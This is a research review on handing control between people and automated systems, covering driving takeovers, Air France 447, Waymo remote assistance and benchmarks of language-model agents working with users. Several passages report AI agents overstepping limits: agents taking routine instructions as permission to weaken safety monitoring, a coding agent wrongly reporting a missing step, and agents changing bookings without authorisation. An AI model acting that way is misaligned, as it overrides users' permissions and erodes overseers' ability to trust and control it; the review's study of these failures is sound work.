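Weighing the cost of waiting works well for meetings, but it isn't enough for a car that is about to leave the roads it can drive on. In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Zilberstein (2015) proposes that planning should put safety first and cost second. He calls a state live if the system can still reach its goal, with a person's help if necessary, and a dead end if it can't. A Mars rover waiting for instructions from Earth with a charged battery is in a live state, but a rover with a flat battery that it can't recharge is at a dead end.

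Zilberstein also distinguishes systems by whether their plans include people. Most robot vacuum cleaners plan only their own actions, so the plan ends when the ground floor is clean. Another design could plan to text its owner for a lift upstairs and then clean the next floor. He calls a system whose plans include people strong if it always stays in a safe state, even when people are slow or make mistakes, and weak if it doesn't.

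*Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) applies this to a car that can drive itself only on some roads, such as well-mapped ones. Exactly one party is in control at any moment. The model lists who is able to drive in each place, and a state is live only if the party in control is on that list, so control must stay with a party that is able to drive.

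When the car needs the driver to take over, it sends increasingly insistent messages. A separate model uses the time left, the last message and noisy sensor readings of the driver to choose the next message. It also estimates how likely the handover is to succeed. The car keeps control during the attempt and pulls over if the handover fails.

The car uses these estimates to choose its route, so it can prepare for a handover long before it is due. Suppose the fastest route leaves the mapped roads just inside a tunnel, where the car can't stop, while another route takes five minutes longer but passes a lay-by before leaving the mapped roads. If the handover at the tunnel fails once in 50 attempts, a planner that only weighs average outcomes might accept the risk to save five minutes, but one that puts live states first would take the longer route.

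This guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the person. Zilberstein assumes that people eventually act. Wray and colleagues assume that the human can drive on every road, which is wrong if she has fallen asleep, and that the car can always abandon a handover safely. In their model, control also changes only if the party in charge tries to pass it on, so a driver who doesn't like what the car is doing can't take the wheel.

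### What the cost table recommends

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) covers cases where the person tries to take control, such as a driver grabbing the wheel. In its Flip-Team model, the agent is in charge. The person can do nothing or try to take over, and the agent can do nothing or request a handover. If both act, control always passes to the person. If only the person acts, the takeover succeeds with probability *p*.

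Suppose that leaving the agent in charge will cost 10 more than human control from now on, perhaps because the road ahead is icy. Switching costs the person 3, since she has to stop what she is doing and concentrate, and a request costs the agent 1. Taking the future cost of human control as zero, the total costs are as follows:

| | Agent does nothing | Agent requests a handover |
|---|---|---|
| **Person does nothing** | 10 | 11 |
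| **Person tries to take over** | 3 + 10(1 − p) | 4 |

An agreed handover carries a penalty of 4, far lower than the penalty for doing nothing. The penalty for an override is 3 + 10(1 − *p*), which is below 4 only when *p* is above 0.9. Otherwise the agent should request a handover and the person should accept.

If the road is only damp and the gap is 3, doing nothing gives a loss of 3 and an agreed handover still gives a loss of 4. An override gives a loss of 3 + 3(1 − p), which is more than 3 unless the override is certain to succeed. The agent should keep control, even though the person would drive better, because switching would lose at least as much as the better driving would gain.

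For any gap *g*, switching cost *h* and request cost *a*, three comparisons settle the matter:

- An agreed handover is better than doing nothing if g > h + a.
- An override is better than doing nothing if p · g > h.
- An agreed handover is better than an override if (1 − p) · g > a.

With these switching costs, an override can be the best option only if *p* is above h / (h + a), which is 3/4. For example, if *p* is 0.8 and the gap is 4.5, an override costs 3.9, compared with 4 for an agreed handover and 4.5 for doing nothing.

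Banik and Hovakimyan's printed theorem doesn't always agree with their table. Under the theorem, the agent stays in charge whenever *g* is less than h/p. On the icy road, with *p* at 0.2, h/p is 15, so the agent stays in charge at a cost of 10, when an agreed handover would cost 4. The same thing happens at any *p* below 0.3.

The mistake is in the proof, which appears in a companion paper, *Flip-Team* (2026). The proof compares doing nothing with an override, and an override with an agreed handover, but never compares doing nothing with an agreed handover. At *p* = 0.2, the person and the agent can reduce the cost only by acting together, because an attempted override costs 11 and so does a request that the person ignores. The error therefore always keeps the agent in charge for too long, and does so when the person is least able to take control without the agent's help.

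The papers also define *p* differently. In the companion paper it is the chance that an attempted override succeeds, which fits the table. In the other it is the chance that the person steps in, but then it is odd that 3 is counted against her in the table for switching even when she doesn't try. In *Flip Co-op*, an earlier version of the model, Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) suggest that *p* falls below 1 because the person and the agent want different things. An override can also fail for more ordinary reasons, as when the woman in the wheelchair can't find the small button.

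Banik and Hovakimyan have tested the model only in simulation. In one test, two control programs played the person and the agent while a small drone descended for three seconds. Switching by their rule gave a control cost of 40.5 (lower is better), compared with 43.2 for the simulated person alone and 45.6 for the agent alone. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%. A simpler rule, which gave the person control whenever the drone was too far from its target, had a control cost of 55.3. This was worse than never switching, so a large error is not enough reason to hand over control.

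Even that result needs some caution, because the paper reports that the person's best policy was to override from the start, when *p* was 0.3, but also calculates that an override couldn't be worthwhile below 0.6. In the companion paper's simulation of a car keeping to its lane, switching reduced a measure of worst-case cost by about 19% compared with the agent alone, but by only about 1% compared with the person alone.

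A supervisor can also check the agent's work more closely without taking over. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to open a script in the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. The agent later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already looked at code containing that step. After the first error, a person could have taken control, checked the agent's later statements more carefully or let it continue. The paper treats how much to check and when to return control as parts of the same decision.

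### Changing the level of autonomy during a task

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) tested handovers with people. Fifty participants played a computer game in which they and a robot sorted deliveries in an office. Only the person could pick up documents, and only the robot could fetch the labels for them. Both could shelve books, and both could answer the doorbell when a new delivery arrived, but participants couldn't see the bell when facing away from it.

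Four groups of ten participants each had a robot with a fixed level of autonomy. Depending on its level, a robot that noticed the doorbell ignored it, asked what to do, suggested answering it, or answered it and told the person. The fifth group's robot changed its level to suit the situation. It brought the person a label if it was confident about which colour they needed, and otherwise asked. Each participant played three eight-minute rounds.

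| Robot's autonomy | Mean score | Robot's messages per round | Share answered or accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 206 | 0 | – |
| Low (asks what to do) | 197 | 73 | 27% |
| Moderate (suggests and waits) | 203 | 38 | 66% |
| High (acts and informs) | 211 | 5 | 15% |
| Adapted to the situation | 220 | 21 | 42% |

The adaptive robot's group had the highest mean score, but the differences in score weren't statistically significant. People did accept significantly more deliveries with the adaptive and high-autonomy robots than with the other three. Since the high-autonomy robot did about as well as the adaptive one on this measure, the benefit probably came from the robot answering the door unasked rather than from changing its level of autonomy.

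The low-autonomy robot shows how handing decisions over can fail. It asked about nine questions a minute, and people responded to roughly one in four. Some said they had missed messages because they were concentrating on their own work, and replying meant moving a hand from the keyboard to the mouse. An agent that plans to wait for an answer needs an estimate of how likely people are to respond, which depends partly on how often it asks.

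Participants wanted the robot to answer the door and shelve books without asking. But they disliked being told to change what they were doing, even when the suggestion was sensible. One participant was irritated when the robot asked them to answer the door because they were already on their way there.

Mistakes did little harm in this game. When the high-autonomy robot brought a label of the wrong colour, most people either corrected it with a command or found a document that matched the label. A robot that asks at the right time should be more valuable when a wrong label can't be corrected, but the experiment didn't test this.

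### A common objective and known costs

All of these models assume that the person and the agent want the same outcome. The Flip-Team table has a single number in each cell, so it leaves out who bears a loss, which often matters in practice. If the man loses 3 points for an interruption and his client gets most of the benefit, he may reasonably ignore the request. The company that sells the assistant may also prefer it to finish tasks without interrupting anyone.

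*Flip Co-op* outlines a version for a person and an agent whose objectives partly differ, so each has their own table of costs. This version searches for a single function that changes by exactly as much as a party's own cost whenever that party alone changes its action. If one exists, the two can be treated as though they had a common objective, but not every pair of tables has such a function.

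The models also require the penalties as inputs, and the agent may be a poor judge of its own driving. If the real gap is 10 and the agent estimates it at 3, it keeps control and incurs a penalty of 10 instead of handing over for a penalty of 4, which leaves it 6 worse off. If the real gap is 3 and it estimates 10, it requests an unnecessary handover and is only 1 worse off. In this example, an unsure agent should lean towards asking, as long as it doesn't ask so often that people stop responding.

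Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating *p* by counting how often the person steps in unasked. This count is hard to interpret because a driver who never intervenes may have good reason to trust the car, or she may have stopped watching the road. The switching cost is also uncertain because it depends on what she is doing when the request comes and how quickly she can work out what is happening.

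Scerri and colleagues assume that any reply from the user is correct. Mirsky and colleagues point out that handing a decision over achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. They think transfer-of-control strategies could still govern today's language-model agents, provided the models behind these strategies also cover whether an action can be undone, what the agent has permission to do and how its tools might behave unexpectedly.

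People can protect themselves from some wrong estimates without knowing what the estimates are. Electric Elves let its users forbid particular actions or require them, and the planner then looked for the best strategy within those limits. Some users barred their assistants from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required their assistants to ask them in situations where they knew they would always answer, such as when they were in their office at the time of a meeting.

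## What happens when a person is suddenly given control?

Most research on takeover requests concerns cars with Level 3 automation on the SAE scale, which drive themselves in limited conditions such as a motorway traffic jam. Unlike at Level 2, the driver doesn't have to watch the road and may read or watch a film, but she must take over when the car asks. She can usually get her hands back on the wheel within a few seconds, but she needs longer to work out what is happening around the car and to steer well.

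### The first touch

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. A common threshold for that input is turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*). An input past the threshold counts as a takeover even if it is wrong, such as a 3-degree turn in the wrong direction.

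Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 520 average times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, and the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparing conditions within the same study gave these differences:

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the deadline | 1.35 seconds longer |
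| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Doing a visual task hands-free, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Having already taken over once in the experiment | 1.00 second shorter |
| A sound instead of only a visual signal (few studies) | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The first row suggests that drivers partly choose how long they take to take over. When they have time to spare, they check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first. A short takeover time may only mean that the situation was urgent, so Zhang and colleagues advise designers against treating a low average as a goal in itself.

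Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. Sometimes they had been monitoring the car and sometimes reading a newspaper, which made their responses slower and more varied. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At the simulated speed of 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Stanton advises designers to accommodate the full range of drivers instead of the mean or median.

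Even the range of takeover times can omit people who never responded. Zhang and colleagues note that these participants have no takeover time, so the published averages exclude them.

### Seeing the road and steering well

In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) studied 30 people on public roads using the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person operates a machine that appears to run itself. While the car seemed to drive itself, participants looked at the road less than in manual driving, and their individual glances away lasted longer. When the request to take over came, they looked towards the instrument cluster, so the signal drew their eyes away from the road just as they needed to look at it.

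Drivers took at least 15 seconds to become as attentive to the road as in manual driving, according to a summary of that research in Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues' *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* That time is more than five times the average takeover time in the 2019 analysis. Another study in real traffic, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues' *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, found that every participant switched the automation off within 10 seconds. Drivers can therefore be in sole charge of the car before they are watching the road as they normally would.

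Steering takes time to recover too. In *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 15 drivers on a test rig took over and steered around an obstacle. They hardly steered during the first second, tended to oversteer between about two and six seconds, and then became steadier. Eye tracking showed that they scanned the mirrors and the road before fixing their gaze on where they wanted to go, but some chose a lane and began steering before they had properly understood the situation. With a shorter warning, they finished this first look sooner, perhaps because they looked less thoroughly. Some of the large steering movements must have come from avoiding the obstacle, so the six seconds can't all be counted as recovery time.

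How quickly drivers take over and how well they then drive also seem to depend on different things. In a simulator experiment, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, especially in their reflexive reactions. Spare mental capacity had more effect on how well they drove and how they rated the experience. A louder alarm could therefore make drivers grab the wheel sooner without improving their driving.

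### What simulators can show

Only five of the 129 studies in the 2019 analysis used a real car. Researchers can put a crashed lorry in front of a distracted driver only in a simulator, where they can also repeat the scene exactly for the next driver. But drivers can't get hurt in a simulator, so they may hurry less or take less care.

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared the 26 simulator drivers with 12 people driving a Tesla Model S on English motorways. None of the requests to take control was urgent.

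| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to take over | 4.56 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Fastest | 1.97 seconds | 1.21 seconds |
| Slowest | 25.75 seconds | 15.41 seconds |

The two sets of times had a similar pattern, and Eriksson and colleagues conclude that simulators are good at showing relative effects, such as which of two conditions is slower. Simulators are less reliable for setting the number of seconds in a regulation.

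The 1.5-second gap between the medians reflects more than the difference between a simulator and a road. Simulator drivers had to press a button on a central touchscreen, while Tesla drivers could just brake or steer. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra driver training, and a safety driver sat beside them. Both groups received a request to switch every 30 to 45 seconds, so neither had much time to lose track of the road.

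On-road studies have the opposite weakness, because researchers can't ethically stage a real emergency on a motorway. A test track is a compromise. In *Automation aftereffects*, Pipkorn found that drivers on a track switched off the automation well before they reached a road-work zone, and none crashed. The after-effects of automation were smaller than in earlier simulator studies, either because the setting was more realistic or because drivers had more time between the request to take over and the hazard.

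### Attention, modes and rusty skills

A driver can look at the road without being ready to act. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes an experiment in which reminders kept drivers' hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, yet drivers still failed to stop the car from hitting an object. Wen and colleagues conclude that the key part of engagement is mental. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze can't confirm mental engagement.

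A driver who is suddenly given control may also have lost track of what the car is doing and why. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in the back of a Wizard-of-Oz car in Dutch traffic jams, with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road. When a request to take over had no visible cause, the assessors searched for one. "I do not know why", one said after taking over. The assessors had kept checking the mirrors while the car drove, and one attributed his alertness to his profession. Ordinary drivers would probably know less about the traffic around them. The study shows what the assessors wanted to know, but not how well they would have steered, because they only pressed buttons to take over.

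Telling drivers why they need to take over may help. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* cites earlier research in which more information about the hazard improved drivers' situation awareness, as measured by their eye movements. Zhang and colleagues found that signals showing the direction of a hazard didn't make drivers take over faster on average, but they note that such signals could still improve what the driver does next.

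Mode confusion means acting as though a system is in a different state from the one it is in. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) observed 16 people on a public highway using a car that offered manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3, and found that they made errors when changing modes. A driver who thinks she is at Level 3 when she is at Level 2 may stop watching the road when she is supposed to monitor it. The assessors felt this uncertainty too, and one described a quick mental check: "Am I driving myself or is it on?"

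Sometimes a car changes mode without warning the driver. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 crash in which a car with Level 2 assistance steered itself onto a curved exit ramp and didn't slow down. The assistance then switched off without a warning, and the car hit the guardrail. In track tests based on this crash and another, two Level 2 cars gave some hazard warnings but never signalled the driver to take over. The tests used only two drivers, so they are better evidence about the cars than about people's reaction times.

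Skills also decline when people don't use them, though at different rates. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls held up fairly well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires as soon as a pilot takes over, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

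### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Nearly four hours into the flight, while the captain was resting and two co-pilots were in the cockpit, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the co-pilots took over, saying "I have the controls."

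Control had passed to the co-pilot within seconds, but the reason was not clear. In its final report (2012), the French accident investigation bureau (BEA) explains that the cockpit display listed several consequences of the fault, including the loss of the autopilot, but no message showed that the computers had rejected the speed readings. The other co-pilot noticed within about ten seconds that they had lost the speed readings, but neither of them began the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which gives pilots a nose angle and engine thrust to set.

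The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, slowed down and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the crew had a much worse problem in the stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had missed the events that would have explained what he saw.

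The stall warning then became misleading, because at very low measured speeds the computers treated the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning came back. The crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

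The BEA found that the co-pilots had not been trained in manual handling at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They were also startled, it was night, and the aircraft had switched to a control mode without its usual protection against stalling. The autopilot had disconnected, so it wasn't counteracting the pilots' inputs as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. Keeping the nose angle and engine power roughly where they had been would probably have kept the aircraft flying until the speed readings recovered. The co-pilot took the controls promptly, but he needed to know that he had time and that the main fault was in those readings.

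### Longer warnings and gradual handovers

Researchers have often tested a seven-second warning for distracted drivers. Liang and colleagues cite studies suggesting that this is too short for many people, and list recommendations of 5 to 15 seconds. Even these may be too short. In eight of the eleven studies they list, the recommended warning is at least as long as the longest one the researchers tested, so we can't tell from those studies whether a longer one would have been better.

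A longer warning doesn't always help drivers take over. *The Impact of Transition Window Duration on Nominal Transitions of Control* (Gaspar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) combined data from several simulator studies of routine handovers. Some drivers failed to take over with warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds. Success was lowest at 4 seconds, but it was also lower at 10 seconds than at 6, 8 or 15. Differences between the studies might explain the dip at 10 seconds. Whatever the length of the warning, drivers had to start responding within a few seconds to succeed, so some may have thought a longer warning meant they could wait before looking up. Liang and colleagues say drivers may also treat a very early request as a false alarm.

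They propose adapting the warning to the driver:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

If the car predicts that a driver holding a phone will need 4 seconds to take control, and the buffer is 6 seconds, it should issue a takeover request 10 seconds before it reaches its limit. The buffer gives her time to understand the scene and allows for errors in the prediction. Prediction is the hard part because the car would have to identify in advance which driver will need 25 seconds.

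A staged request depends less on prediction. *When there is no rush to take over* studies a multi-stage request for motorway exits, which a car can anticipate well in advance. The car could announce the exit early, ask the driver to put down her phone and look at the road, and only then ask her to steer. In the Dutch study, an orange screen signalled a non-urgent request and a red screen an urgent one. Only 4 of the 54 non-urgent requests escalated to red, though the participants were unusually attentive.

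The driver can also take over the steering gradually instead of all at once, and Wang and colleagues describe shared control as a way to do this. Suppose a bend requires 4 degrees of steering and the software commands that amount, but the driver, who has just looked up, turns the wheel 12 degrees. If she has a quarter of the control and the software has the rest, the combined command is 6 degrees. Her share can then rise as her steering settles.

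Gradually transferring control by blending the driver's steering with the software's works only while the software still steers well. If the software is handing over because it can no longer detect the lane markings, its steering angle may be wrong, and blending would dilute the driver's correct response. A gradual transfer can also leave the driver unsure how much of the steering is hers. It is therefore better suited to a planned exit than to a sensor failure.

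### When nobody responds

A car also needs a fallback for when the driver has fallen asleep or fainted. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, a form of Level 3 automation. It requires the car to keep driving after a takeover request and to escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't take over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a controlled stop with its hazard lights on. The car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, but it may start immediately if there is a severe failure.

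For planned events such as a motorway exit, the car has to request a takeover early enough that it could still stop in time. At 130 kilometres an hour, it covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds. It then needs about 160 metres more to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre. The car therefore has to make the request more than half a kilometre ahead, which is feasible for a mapped exit but often not for an unexpected obstacle such as a fallen ladder.

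A car stopped in a motorway lane is itself a hazard. Bazilinskyy and colleagues explain that the regulation originally limited these systems to 60 kilometres an hour. A 2022 amendment allows up to 130, but only for cars that can change lanes during the manoeuvre, which could let them reach the hard shoulder. Some carmakers have since paused their Level 3 systems because of cost, weak demand and the narrow conditions in which the systems work.

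National laws add duties for drivers and manufacturers. German law allows the driver to turn her attention away from the road but requires her to stay alert enough to take over without delay, either when the car asks or when it is obvious that she should. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a car that issues such requests to deal safely with a driver who doesn't respond. The second approach relies less on the driver's readiness. (Who is legally to blame after a failed handover is a separate matter.)

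Air France 447 couldn't stop in mid-flight the way a car can stop on the hard shoulder. When an agent can't stop safely, it has to keep the situation stable for as long as it can while the person works out what is wrong.

### Asking for an answer instead of a driver

Robotaxis have no driver, so they need another way to get human help. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described its system, which it calls fleet response, in a 2024 article. If a car can't determine which lane a row of traffic cones has closed, it can send the question and its camera views to a remote worker. The worker can answer or suggest a path, but the software keeps control of the car and can reject the suggestion.

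When a remote worker answers a question from the software, she makes one decision and the software keeps driving. She doesn't have to find a steering wheel or correct a skid, and a delay in the video connection matters less than it would if she were steering. She still hasn't seen what led up to the question, so it has to include enough information for her to answer it.

Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey in a February 2026 letter that about 70 of these workers were on duty worldwide at any time. Its fleet had around 3,000 cars, so there was roughly one worker for every 43 cars. That is enough as long as few cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark and Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests for confirmation that they could proceed. Waymo acknowledged that some cars had to wait for a response, which added to the congestion.

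A prompt answer can also be wrong. According to a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly said no, and the car drove past the bus. The software kept control of the car throughout, but it relied on the worker for the fact that determined whether it should move.

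## How well do language-model agents share control with their users?

In conversation, users can easily state their goals, along with reasons and exceptions that they couldn't express with a joystick or steering wheel. For example, a man with a busy week can type "find another time for the budget meeting, but leave the client call where it is". If a woman in a wheelchair can only push a joystick, the chair's software has to infer which room she wants.

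Users often don't state the limits of their permission, though. The chair's user doesn't need to forbid it from writing to her employer, because it can't. But a language-model assistant acts through software tools, and a tool that can send email can usually send any message to anyone. When the man says "sort out Tuesday", he probably means that the assistant may move an internal meeting, but he may not mean that it can cancel on a client or tell his colleagues about the dentist. He is unlikely to state these limits, because a human secretary would already know them.

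An agent can understand the goal but misjudge what it is allowed to do to reach it. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### When the user has tools too

In most earlier tests of customer-service agents, only the agent could change anything, and the user just supplied information. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the user tools as well. In its telecom section, a customer's phone isn't working properly. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records, including one that turns on roaming for a customer's line. The customer has 30 tools for the phone itself, such as checking the status bar or switching off airplane mode. Neither can use the other's tools, so the agent has to tell the customer what to do and work out from the replies whether it helped.

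*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of exchange into four steps: the agent gives an instruction, the user acts, the user confirms, and the agent verifies the result. The sequence breaks if the instruction is unclear or the user does nothing.

In τ²-bench, another language model, GPT-4.1, plays the customer by following a script. Barres and colleagues combined common faults into 2,285 tasks and used 114 of them. Heng counts 71 tasks whose reference solution includes actions by both the agent and the customer. A program then checks whether the phone works, so the agent gets no credit for a friendly conversation if the fault remains.

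To separate the difficulty of guiding a customer from that of solving the problem, Barres and colleagues also tested the agent alone, with a written summary of the fault and control of every tool, including the customer's. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks when it had to guide a customer through fixing a phone, 18 points fewer than when it worked alone. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, scored 25 points lower with a customer than alone.

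The agents had trouble working out the correct steps as well as talking the customer through them. When Barres and colleagues gave the agent the full list of steps and left it only to get them done with the customer, it solved more tasks. Without the list, agents working with a customer solved almost none of the tasks that needed more than seven actions. Agents working alone also did badly on these long tasks, so the gap between working alone and guiding a customer was smaller.

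The customer's manner also mattered. The agents tended to do better with a customer profiled as a patient office administrator of 41 than with one profiled as a retired librarian of 64 who gets flustered by terms such as "VPN". Surprisingly, customers with no profile were at least as hard to help as the librarian.

### Scores near 100%

Those models date from early 2025, and the standard test has since become easy for the best models. Artificial Analysis, an independent company, runs its own version, the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, on which the top three scores in November 2026 ranged from 98.8% to 99.1%. It doesn't list scores for the same models working alone, but even if they solved every task alone, having to guide a customer would lower their scores by only about one point.

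When several models get nearly perfect scores on a test, their scores show little about how they differ. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the nine tests behind the company's current overall ranking, and this test isn't one of them.

The high scores also don't cover some common difficulties. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice, which an agent has to bridge by working out what the customer misunderstands. The standard test also doesn't withdraw permission partway through a task. Heng used the same telecom tasks in the experiments with out-of-date account figures, and also included cases where a valid action became invalid during the conversation. In seven tasks where Heng expected a simple check of company policy to be enough, GPT-6 Sol made the error under test in 14 of 34 episodes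 without the check and in none of 35 with it. Having the surrounding software check permission at the moment of action is safer than relying on the agent's earlier understanding.

Sierra, the company behind τ²-bench, has released harder tests. In the banking part of its *τ³-Bench*, the agent has to find the right rules among 698 documents before it can help. GPT-5.2, the best model at launch, solved about 25% of the tasks, and only 40% when given exactly the documents it needed. Sierra's later update, which discussed Claude Opus 4.7, put the remaining room for improvement at about 63 points, which implies a best score of about 37%.

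Another part of τ³-bench tests agents that speak with customers. At launch, the three voice systems solved 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio, but 26% to 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. In one kind of failure, the customer says "yes" to confirm a cancellation, the noise drowns it out, and the agent keeps asking. These scores depend on how hard both the task and the conversation are, so they don't show whether the old gap returns on harder tasks.

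### Whose move is it?

An agent that guides people well still has to judge when to involve them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a maze game in *Who Takes the Lead?*. The agent and a person each had a piece on the board, and the team won as soon as either piece reached the target. Only one piece could move per turn, so the agent either moved its own or let the person move, with or without recommending a direction. The agent could see the whole maze, while the person saw only the area around their own piece.

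The shortest route was always five moves, and the team had ten turns. The agent started two moves closer to the target than the person in a third of the games, two moves farther away in another third, and at the same distance in the rest. Four models played 120 games each. Li and colleagues also tested each model alone on 50 mazes. The last three columns below show how often the agent gave the person the first move.

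| Model | Mazes solved alone | Agent closer | Level | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

Averaged over all the games, the three strong models gave the person about 28% of first moves, and Command R gave them 42.5%. The higher share doesn't show that Command R collaborated better, because it gave the person the first move more often when the two were equally close than when the person was closer. Its team also finished only 17.5% to 45% of the games, depending on the starting positions, while the other teams finished at least 87.5%.

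An agent can be right to involve people rarely. If the agent is five moves from the target and the person is seven moves away, giving the person a move wastes a turn. Asking the user about a meeting that the assistant could safely reschedule by itself also wastes a turn. To judge whether an agent involves people too little, researchers need to know what it can do alone and what the person could add.

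Even when the person was closer, the strong models moved their own piece first about one time in five. This did little harm if they then changed course. Qwen's team averaged 5.18 turns in these games, which is the average you would get if the team wasted one turn in 17.5% of them.

Whenever a model gave up a first move, it also recommended a direction. The agent could see the whole maze and faced no penalty for giving advice, so it had little reason to withhold it, and the advice need not reflect a reluctance to let people decide. The person's main advantage in this design was a better starting position. The man with the busy week instead has the advantage of knowing about the school concert, and the maze doesn't test whether an agent would recognise that.

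All four human players were among the paper's authors, so they knew what the experiment was about. They also reused ten mazes, and the 95% interval around GPT 5.6 Sol's 82.5% runs from 60% to 100%. The difference between almost never and about 80% is too large for this uncertainty to explain. The broader claim that more capable models choose more selectively has less support because it depends on a single weak model, Command R. That model dates from 2024 and ran without step-by-step reasoning, so it differed from the others in more than its ability to solve mazes. The prompt also called the partner a "teammate" and never mentioned a human, so the models may not have known they were playing with one.

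### How much participation helps

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly varied the person's role in the work. It adapted 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining, with a language model playing the person. In one task, an airline customer wants the cheapest economy flights for the following day. When the agent worked alone, it kept the original business-class cabin and changed the booking without authorisation. When it worked in partnership with the simulated customer, it asked about the cabin, flights and airport, obtained approval and made the correct booking.

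Across five models, working with a simulated person raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points over working alone, but the effect varied widely. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 13.3% to 66.7% on research tasks but fell from 16.1% to 9.7% on airline tasks, a difference of two tasks out of 31. The small model Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing overall, apparently because it couldn't use what the person told it. Claude Sonnet 4 failed every research task, both alone and with the person. It usually delivered a proposal, but the person took only 11% of the steps, so it seems to have consulted too little and finished too early.

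In another version, the simulated person volunteered a fixed piece of information at a set point instead of mostly responding to the agent. GPT-4.1's success rose from 52.2% to 63.5% on coding tasks and from 66.7% to 70% on research tasks. Overall, it solved 27 tasks that it had failed when the person mostly responded, but failed 13 that it had solved. In these new failures, the information came too early or distracted the agent by repeating what it already had.

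Wu and colleagues also separated three ways for a person to take part: answering questions before the agent commits to a course of action, giving feedback on work in progress, and authorising actions. Most rows below show the share of tasks that GPT-4.1 had failed alone and then solved. For tasks that need approval, the figure is the share in which the agent never took a protected action without authorisation.

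| What the task involves | Answers only | Feedback only | Authorisation only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 48% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| A hidden requirement | 29% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| Approval for a protected action | 51% | 54% | 100% | 97% |
| Several people's requirements | 18% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| Repeated checking | 14% | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| A goal that changes midway | 22% | 33% | 11% | 44% |

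The approval row is the most relevant to limits that users leave unsaid. When the agent could ask questions but had no way to request approval, it went ahead without approval in about half the tasks. A user can answer every question about what they want without agreeing to the action. Designers should therefore build a separate approval step for actions such as sending money or cancelling a booking.

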